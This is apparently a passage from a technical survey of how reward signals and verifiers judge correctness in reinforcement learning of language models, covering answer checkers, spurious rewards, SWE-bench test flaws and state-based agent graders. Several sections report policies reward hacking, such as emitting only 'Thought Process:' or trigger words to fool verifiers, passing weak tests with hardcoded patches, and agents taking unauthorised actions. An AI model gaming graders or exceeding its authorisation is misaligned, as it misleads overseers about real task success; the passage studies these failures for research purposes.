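A has the higher expected rating, but B earns more reward because it has a better chance of being excellent. A response certain to get a 4 would earn nothing, the same as one certain to get a 1. With the same labels, the formula determines whether the policy is rewarded for being reliably good or occasionally outstanding. A response's reward can also change depending on which other responses are in the model's input.

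### Graders that write before they score

A generative grader writes out an assessment before giving its score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version, which writes its own principles for the prompt, then critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10. DeepSeek trained the grader by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise. When there was only one response, the score had to match the label exactly to receive +1.

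The reward in this training depends only on the final scores. A critique that gives a bad reason for preferring the right response could still receive +1. The developer also doesn't choose the principles, so the definition of a good response can change from one prompt to the next.

Removing the principles lowered the grader's average accuracy over four sets of tests from 69.9% to 67.5%. The grader writes a different assessment each time, so DeepSeek can also run it repeatedly and add up the scores. With 32 runs, average accuracy rose to 71.0%, and to 72.8% when a second model picked out the better half of the assessments.

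A grader that writes out its reasoning isn't always better at judging correctness than a Bradley-Terry model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models struggle to learn whether a maths answer is correct and rely on clues such as how detailed the solution is. They may well rely on such clues, but when Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on comparable data, it scored 66.7% on the tests of correctness, while their generative grader scored 59.8%. The generative grader had the higher average because it did much better on another set of tests.

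Reasoning doesn't help with every quality. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their yes-or-no grader that reasons before it answers. It scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, up from 76.3%, but only 83.8% on PrincipleBench, down from 91.6%. It also took more than 100 times as long. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as repetition. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning version also did worse on PrincipleBench's accuracy pairs (84.0% against 89.4%). It was also built on a different language model, which may account for some of the gap.

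The kind of reasoning also matters. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds. For broad reasoning, they merged several independent assessments of the same responses into one list of criteria. For deep reasoning, the grader first solved the task itself, then judged the responses against its solution. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on written examples of each kind, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

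| Reasoning in the examples | Preference, examples only | Correctness, examples only | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Broad for preference, deep for correctness | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

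One example is a chemistry question about which reaction is most likely. The wrong response was longer and went through every option. The broad grader preferred it for being comprehensive, while the deep grader worked out the answer and chose the right response. In another example, a user asked a question in Japanese and one response was in English. The broad grader detected the mismatch because language was on its list. The deep grader mainly evaluated the historical content and chose the English response.

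After training on examples alone, each kind of reasoning helped with one task and hurt the other. After reinforcement learning, deep reasoning was as good as broad reasoning at judging preference and 6.2 points better at judging correctness. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by using both, but their results suggest that a grader that only judges correctness does better by solving the problem first than by checking a longer list of criteria.

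## Correctness as a match with a known answer

A grader with the right answer can check whether a response gives the same answer without solving the problem itself. Developers therefore collect mathematics, science and short factual questions with reference answers, define what counts as a match, and mark a response correct if its final answer matches.

### Extracting and comparing answers

The verifier first extracts the final answer from the response. Developers usually tell the policy to put the answer in a marked place, such as a box, because finding an unmarked answer takes guesswork. If a response ends with "the probability is 0.5, or 1 in 2", a program that takes the last number extracts 2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

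The verifier then normalises the answer by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop, and compares the result with the reference. If the reference is 1/2, the answers 1/2, 0.5 and "one half" are all correct, but which of them earn the reward depends on the method of comparison.

| Extracted answer | String matching | Symbolic algebra | Language model told to accept equivalent forms |
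|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Accepts | Accepts | Should accept |
| 0.5 | Rejects | Accepts | Should accept |
| one half | Rejects | Can't parse it | Should accept |

A developer can add string rules that convert decimals and number words, but a policy can always write an answer in a form that no rule covers. An algebra program such as SymPy subtracts one answer from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to 0. This works for 0.5 but not for "one half", and a response that can't be checked normally gets a reward of 0.

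When a language model checks answers against the known answer, its prompt defines what counts as a match. The prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists pairs that count as equal, such as 1/2 and 0.5, 10 2/3 and 32/3, and x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1). It also instructs the model to be strict about numerical values and signs.

A check for mathematical equivalence can accept a response that doesn't do the task. If the task is to factorise x² − 1, a response that just repeats x² − 1 is mathematically equal to the reference, (x − 1)(x + 1). An algebra program would accept it, and so would a language model that followed this prompt exactly.

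Units can cause a checker to reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". If the reference is 3 hours, a checker that drops the units rejects 180 minutes and accepts 3 minutes. The paper also gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, but a verifier can match them only if it uses the fact that the question is about angles.

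Numerical answers also need a rule for how much error to accept. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. With a reference of 10,000, it accepts 10,001, which is reasonable for a pressure in pascals but wrong for a count of possible arrangements. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. The same rule is too strict for other questions, and would reject 3.14 for π because the two differ by about 0.05%.

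### How often verifiers are wrong

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning and ran the results through four checkers. Any rejection is therefore a mistake by the checker. The table counts only the kinds of rewriting that each checker is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation, then fractions written as decimals or the reverse |
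| String, numerical and algebraic checks in turn | 87.3% | Couldn't parse the answer |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, disagreed on half of the rewrites. Many of the errors were trivial. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. String matching probably did best because so many of the rewrites changed only the formatting, but it rejected a quarter of the rewrites that swapped fractions and decimals. Real responses contain these variations in different proportions, so these percentages are not the error rates to expect in training.

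A checker produces a false negative when it rejects a right answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. On real maths responses, checkers mostly produce false negatives. Huang and colleagues tested three checkers, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of the right answers. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to parse.

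*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers with language models on 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people judged every response. A second, harder set has 1,000 responses on which five language models split three to two.

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average | Average, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
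| Math-Verify (checker) | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| xVerify-0.5B (trained verifier) | 79.6% | 74.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained verifier) | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (prompted) | 88.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b (prompted) | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 87.9% |

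Rejecting every response would score 50% on the ordinary set, so Math-Verify is almost useless for text answers. On the hard set, where 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, rejecting everything would score 70.9%, not far below Math-Verify's 76.0%. Llama's 54.7% looks worse than it is because Llama was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the hard set, and at most three of the five could be right about any response in it.

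Language models that judge answers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on 500 MATH problems, where a checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Since checkers rarely accept wrong answers, Huang and colleagues kept the checker and had a small language model re-examine only the responses the checker rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version of the reward. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the checker alone and to 57.3% with both, which took 25.7% more training time.

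They then trained the small language model specifically to verify answers. It became more accurate on stored responses, but the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6%. The policy's reward kept rising without a matching rise in real accuracy because it had found text that the verifier wrongly accepted. When Huang and colleagues added patterns such as garbled text to responses, they could easily fool every verifier that writes out its reasoning. Verifiers that output only a verdict were much harder to fool.

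### One verifier for many subjects

Exact matching is weakest when the answer is a phrase. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for such answers from 638,000 college exam questions in subjects ranging from medicine to law. The questions were originally multiple-choice and in Chinese. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options, so that the policy has to write the answer itself, and used a language model to translate the questions into English.

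To train the verifier, they had a 7-billion-parameter policy write four responses to each of 40,000 questions. A 72-billion-parameter model, the teacher, then judged whether each response matched the reference. The resulting 160,000 verdicts trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier that reads the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 or 0. The reward is the share of probability that it gives to 1:

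reward = probability of 1 / (probability of 1 + probability of 0)

If the verifier gives 1 a probability of 0.63 and 0 a probability of 0.27, the reward is 0.7. Su and colleagues argue that graded rewards help when correctness is partial or ambiguous. But as with an outcome reward model, a reward of 0.7 is how likely the verifier is to judge the answer right, not how much of the answer is right.

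| Reward in training | Accuracy on 6,000 test questions |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 15.0% |
| Exact match | 24.2% |
| 7B verifier, verdict of 1 or 0 | 27.3% |
| 7B verifier, probability | 31.2% |
| 72B teacher, probability | 30.3% |

Replacing exact matching with the verifier's verdicts added 3.1 points, and using probabilities instead of verdicts added another 3.9. When the verifier was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model without the special training, the policy ended at 10.9%, below where it started. Su and colleagues think small models of this kind assign too low a probability to right answers.

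As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching.

One weakness of these results is that the teacher also graded the test. If the policy had learned to exploit errors that the verifier picked up from its teacher, the test would have counted those responses as correct. Su and colleagues compared the teacher with human judges on 500 responses and found strong agreement, but the reference answers in the exam set are only about four words long, so the agreement may not extend to longer ones. The policy trained with the verifier also led the one trained with exact matching by only 1.0 point on standard maths benchmarks and 2.3 points on three general benchmarks.

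Some developers reward free-text answers for their similarity to the known answer instead of marking them right or wrong. *OmniSapiens* (Ong, Boughorbel and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to interpret social behaviour from text, images and sound. For classification, such as naming an emotion, a response earns 1 if its label matches the known answer exactly and 0 otherwise. For free-text answers, the reward is the cosine similarity between the response and the known answer. Each text is converted into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This gives credit for paraphrases, but it can also score "she is angry" and "she is not angry" as similar.

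### How the definition selects the questions

If correctness means matching a known answer, questions without one can't be used for training. Microsoft AI collected problems from textbooks, academic papers, forums and competitions, and dropped those with no checkable answer, such as open-ended forum discussions. The resulting dataset has more than 5 million samples. Its hardest portion has more than 550,000 question-answer pairs.

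Originally, 56.1% of the problems were open-ended questions, 33.3% were proofs and 10.6% were multiple choice. A policy can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and checking a proof requires a stronger AI judge, so Microsoft AI had a language model rewrite both kinds as questions with a definite answer. It ran each rewrite three times and dropped the problem if the results didn't agree. It kept a few multiple-choice questions so that the policy would stay familiar with the format.

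Rewriting a proof problem as a question with a known answer can change what the policy learns. For example, "Prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n²" might become "What do the first n odd numbers add up to?" A policy could answer that by adding up a few cases and spotting the pattern, without proving it.

Some reference answers are also wrong. To find them, Microsoft AI had models of four ability levels attempt each problem several times. If the strongest model rarely produced the reference answer, either the problem was hard or the reference was wrong. A judge then compared the reference with the model's most common answer, with the two unlabeled and in random order. Microsoft AI dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer and kept it as a hard problem if the judge preferred the reference.

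When the judge makes the same mistake as the model, this filter throws out a sound problem that the model can't yet solve, which is the kind the model could learn most from.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Any response that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning earns the full reward, as the nonsensical solution to the cookie problem did. The verifier in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* checks only the last line of a response. Su and colleagues explain that most researchers judge the final answer because nobody can yet assess individual steps reliably. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer wants valid reasoning, such a response counts as a false positive. The error rates above are based on the final answer alone, so they leave these cases out.

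Lucky answers matter most on hard problems. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time and valid reasoning always does. If 80 of 100 responses to an easy problem use valid reasoning, about 1 of the 81 rewarded responses is lucky. If only 2 of 100 responses to a hard problem use valid reasoning, about 5 of the 7 rewarded responses are lucky, so most of the reward reinforces faulty reasoning.

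### Random and wrong rewards that still raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on how much the reward's accuracy matters. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. The table gives the gains they reported on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
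|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the policy's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching the correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Using the required format | 13.8 |

The useless rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues therefore think training brought out something Qwen could already do. Before training, Qwen wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of responses. After training with useless rewards, it did so in more than 90%.

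Random rewards can have this effect because of clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72, but it can't reach the upper limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts some decreases in the probability of common tokens but no increases. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, so the net effect is to slightly favour what the model already tends to write.

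*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little benefit, or even harm, on Llama-3.1-8B. It argues that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

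The starting scores may also have been too low, which would exaggerate every gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and the officially published scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat template, so part of an apparent gain can come from adapting to the prompt format.

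*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both main explanations, clipping bias and contamination. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. It argues against contamination on the grounds that its training data doesn't overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't rule out the suspicion that Qwen had seen the test problems.

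*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) adds evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. The paper reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Some prompts also had an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy after training differed sharply depending on whether that instruction was present, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

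Contamination and existing habits could both have contributed. Either way, a higher score after training isn't good evidence that the reward was measuring correctness, especially on an old benchmark. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Huang and colleagues and Su and colleagues also used Qwen models, but they compared different rewards on the same starting model, which is safer than relying on the total gain.

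### Adding errors on purpose

Gupta and Joshi explain with a simple formula why training can survive many random errors. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference in reward, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier, is 0.7:

difference = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If the difference is above 0, the policy should still improve, but more slowly. At 0 it has nothing to learn from, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers.

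In results included in the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which reduces the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. With half of the questions reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

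Real labelling errors are less random, since a wrong reference may well be an answer that the policy is also likely to produce. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) simulated such errors by replacing reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the references replaced. They got worse on graph problems once 50% were replaced, and Llama did so in maths and science at the same level. Llama's training reward in maths was almost the same regardless of how many references were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers it was given.

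Zhu and Kang, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found that errors of this kind reduced accuracy more steadily. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points lower when all the labels were meant to be wrong. In an earlier dataset of labels meant to be wrong, 16.4% were actually right, because references were incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. Experiments that don't check for this can make training look more tolerant of errors than it is.

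The most damaging errors are false positives that the policy can trigger at will. Egashira and colleagues gave a policy arithmetic problems and a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When the verifier instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't spread, because it yielded too little reward compared with solving the problem. Zhao and colleagues saw the same failure with a language model as the verifier and no planted trigger. The verifier tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and by the end 94% of the policy's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

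## Correctness as passing tests or reaching an end state

A program can be correct without looking like any stored solution, so graders usually judge code by running it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version, in which the reward is 1 if the program passes every test within three seconds and 0 otherwise.

Microsoft AI attaches limits on running time and memory to each of its 160,000 competition problems. Without a time limit, a program stuck in an infinite loop would hold up training. The limit also makes speed part of the definition of "correct", since a slow method may pass the small tests but run out of time on the large ones.

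If programs are rewarded for the share of tests they pass, instead of only for passing all of them, a useless program can still earn some reward. For example, if a problem has a yes-or-no answer and the correct answer is "no" in half the tests, a program that always prints "no" earns half the reward. Developers usually hide the tests from the policy, which could otherwise write a program that just stores the expected outputs.

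### A bug fix and its two sets of tests

In software engineering tasks, the policy is given an existing project and an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature. It explores the code, runs commands and edits files to produce a set of changes called a patch. Two sets of tests grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must keep passing, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The patch normally earns 1 if it passes every test in both sets, and 0 otherwise.

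OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bug in a function from the algebra program SymPy. The function looks for a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. For example, it didn't return 0 for n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, although 289 is 17 × 17. Suppose the fail-to-pass test is this example, and the pass-to-pass test is n = 2, a = 2 and p = 7, where the function correctly returns 3.

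| Patch | Fail-to-pass test | Pass-to-pass test | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fails | Passes | 0 |
| Always return 0 | Passes | Fails | 0 |
| Return 0 whenever p divides a | Passes | Passes | 1 |
| Return 0 only for the numbers in the issue | Passes | Passes | 1 |

The last patch leaves the bug in place for all other numbers, and only more tests would catch it. The third patch is a correct fix, but it would probably score 0 on the real task because the developers had fixed three bugs together and their tests cover all three, while the task describes only this one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

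### How Microsoft AI built its software tasks

Microsoft AI started from 102 million pull requests, proposed changes to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It kept accepted changes that touched fewer than 15 files, included both code and tests, and had a linked issue. That left 4.87 million candidates, most of which failed at a later stage.

| Requirement | Tasks left | Share of candidates |
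|---|---|---|
| Suitable change with a linked issue | 4.87 million | 100% |
| An AI agent can build a working copy of the project | 2.08 million | 42.8% |
| At least one test goes from failing to passing | 745,452 | 15.3% |
| The grader gives the expected results in the training system | 265,617 | 5.5% |

To find usable tests, Microsoft AI ran each project's tests twice, first with the new tests on the old code and then with the developers' fix added. In the last stage, it checked over several trials that an empty patch failed and the developers' fix passed. It also dropped tasks whose results changed between identical runs.

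These checks show that the tests can distinguish the original code from one known fix, but not that a different correct fix would pass. Many of the issues had descriptions too vague to ensure that, such as "fix things", and the expected behaviour appeared only in the hidden tests. Microsoft AI therefore had an agent rate each task for clarity, test quality, feasibility and the risk of leaking the solution. The agent rewrote the descriptions of low-quality tasks to match the tests, while trying not to reveal the solution.

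### Requirements that appear only in the tests

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem but has no function with that name fails, so the label depends on whether the policy guessed or remembered the name. On a similar task, GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes that a later version had added the parameter the tests required.

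SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI re-examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These were the hardest tasks for the model, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, including some with tests that are too weak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks, leaving 642.

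Training tasks get less scrutiny than benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* Two language models compared each requirement in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. If either model flagged a requirement as possibly unfair, AI agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if a fix the models judged reasonable failed the tests.

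By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged were flawed, though that figure depends on the language models' judgement. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code settled what was required.

One flawed task, from the data analysis library pandas, is to add a warning. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight responses, all eight patches added a warning, but only two reproduced that sentence. The usual formula gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so the policy learns to reproduce the developers' wording, even though four of the six failed no other test.

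Developers often drop tasks that the policy never solves, assuming they are too hard. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of the original tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks were flawed, compared with 20% of those solved sometimes. But a task the policy never solves gives every response the same reward, so it contributes almost nothing to training. Flawed tasks affect training mainly when the policy sometimes passes them, and this filter keeps those tasks.

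They trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks, three times on each set. The table gives the average share of benchmark tasks solved.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

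Individual runs varied by several points, so the differences are only suggestive. But every run on the audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on the original tasks.

### Wrong programs that pass

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A patch changes how one function escapes special characters but leaves out a matching change needed in another function, which turns web addresses into links. The patch passes because the tests check only the first function's output and never run the second.

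To find out how common such patches are, *UTBoost* (2025), *SWE-ABS* (2026) and *SWE-Proof* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench tasks and ran them on patches that had passed the original tests.

| Source | Patches examined | Share that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Lite, only tasks with tests found to be weak | 28.4% |
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Verified, only tasks with tests found to be weak | 15.7% |
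| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified, 30 leading systems | About 20% |
| *SWE-Proof* | SWE-bench Verified | 26.8% |

New tests can be unfair too. *SWE-Proof* counted an agent's patch as wrong if it failed any test that the developers' fix passed, so it may also have rejected patches that made a different but acceptable choice. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if two language models both judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the developers' fix had left unchanged. Even under this narrower rule, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong, and the two models did not agree that another 37.3% were right.

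They then added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. The training reward fell by about 13 points on the tasks with new tests, but the policy hardly learned to pass those tests more often, and its benchmark scores barely changed. The scores could not have shown whether the policy was writing fewer wrong patches, because the benchmarks' own tests accept wrong patches.

Tests check code only on the inputs someone chose. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead rewards progress towards a machine-checked proof that the code is correct for every input.

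### Rewarding a model for writing better tests

A language model can write extra tests, but each test needs an input that exposes mistakes and the correct output for that input. Suppose the task is to print the largest number in a list. The input 3, 5, 2 catches few wrong programs. The input −3, −5 also catches programs that start with 0 as the largest number so far, but the test must give −3 as the correct output.

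Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to read a problem and write five tests. Their reward has three main parts, with equal weights:

- the share of tests that are fully correct
- the share of known wrong programs that the correct tests catch
- the share that the inputs would catch if all the expected outputs were right

The third part rewards the policy for finding a revealing input even when it miscalculates the output. Smaller terms cover matters such as format. Liang and colleagues also trained a version without the second and third parts to see what those parts added.

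| Training | Fully correct tests | Wrong programs caught | Wrong programs the inputs could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59% | 12.23% | 24.06% |
| 50 steps, no reward for catching programs | 47.04% | 14.36% | 21.60% |
| 50 steps, full reward | 40.66% | 13.67% | 24.43% |
| 75 steps, full reward | 42.54% | 14.15% | 25.27% |

When the policy was rewarded for correctness but not for catching wrong programs, it chose easier test inputs. After the same amount of training, it still caught slightly more wrong programs than the policy trained with the full reward, because more of its tests had the right output. The policy trained with the full reward kept choosing harder inputs but often got their outputs wrong.

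After 75 steps, all five tests were correct on only 7.28% of problems. Using such tests as a reward without checking them would penalise many correct programs, because a correct program fails any test whose expected output is wrong.

### Predicting the result without running the code

Microsoft AI discarded more than half of its candidates because they could not be run automatically. A model that predicts from the code alone whether a patch is correct could score those too. It can also rank patches with the same test result.

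Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a grader of this kind on records of agents' work, labelled by whether the final patch passed the fail-to-pass tests. The score is the probability the grader gives to "yes" as opposed to "no". It scored a successful attempt above a failed one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on which model had written them, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max raised that model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

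In reinforcement learning, they combined the score, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

- tests pass: reward = 1 + score
- tests fail: reward = score
- agent doesn't finish: reward = score − 0.5

A patch that fails can't receive a higher reward than one that passes, but the policy can still learn from a group in which every patch failed. A smaller model trained on both test results and the score solved 54.8% of the benchmark, compared with 51.8% when trained on test results alone. When trained on the score alone, it improved quickly at first but then did worse than when trained on both.

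A grader that is good at picking the best attempt can still be bad for training. Two early versions improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training with one collapsed. That version was much worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones overall. This matters more for reinforcement learning, which uses every score, than for selection, which uses only the highest.

In 2026 papers, models' accuracy at judging code varied widely with the question and the method. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), models judged their own programs without running them. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on right and wrong programs, was between 57.2% and 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. On one benchmark, a model was far too lenient, accepting 71.7% of its programs when only 40.2% passed the tests. The agents in *Agentic Code Reasoning*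 (2026) were 93% accurate at judging whether two patches are equivalent, but this requires a second patch to compare with.

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a patch and the text of its tests, and asked whether the patch would pass. The agents could read the project but not run it. The F1 score measured how well they identified bad patches, and is high only if an agent finds most of the bad patches and raises few false alarms. An ordinary agent using the model GLM-5 scored 0.256 out of 1. The score rose to 0.543 when the agent had to work through individual tests and cite the relevant code before giving a verdict.

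He et al. consider wrong acceptances worse than wrong rejections in training, because a policy can learn to exploit wrong acceptances, while a wrong rejection only wastes a response. But the pandas warning shows that wrong rejections can also teach the policy something undesirable if they depend on a detail such as wording.

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) scored patches against a checklist that an agent wrote after exploring the project. A passing patch outscored a failing one for the same task about 83% of the time. Writing the checklist cost about 25 cents per task, and scoring each patch cost half a cent.

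Most of these figures use the test results as ground truth. If the tests reject a correct fix, a grader that accepts it is counted as wrong. Some of the disagreements that Gerek and colleagues examined arose because the tests didn't match the task.

### Correctness as a required final state

An agent that handles customer requests or operates a computer may produce no program to test. Developers can instead check what the agent has changed. Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle. The correct result is a database in which the order is marked as returned and there is one refund of the right amount. *RC-GRPO* (2026) uses this as one part of its reward:

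state reward = 1 if the final state equals the reference state, 0 otherwise

An agent may find an order by its number or by the customer's email address, since both lead to the same state. The grader in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) gets its reference state by replaying the correct actions. For tasks on a computer, a grader can check whether the right files exist and have the right contents.

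The score depends on how much of the state the grader compares. If it checks only whether the refund was made, the agent can also cancel another customer's order and still earn full reward. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the records more fully, so its grader detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. But a full comparison can be too strict when several results are acceptable. If a customer asks for any morning flight and the reference state contains one particular flight, the grader would reject all the other morning flights. When the agent works on a computer, logs and temporary files also change, so the developer has to choose which files to compare.

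Some effects, such as revealing confidential information in conversation, leave no record, so comparing records cannot detect them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore adds a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message to 30 of its cases.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in simulated office work. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the agent also did something the user hadn't authorised. Such actions were about twice as common on tasks that depended on existing data or involved several tools.

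*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a much higher figure for broken procedures. Of 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned full reward, 48 broke at least one rule about how to do the task. This count is weak evidence of harm, because the most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. How an agent does a task is a separate quality from correctness and needs its own criteria.

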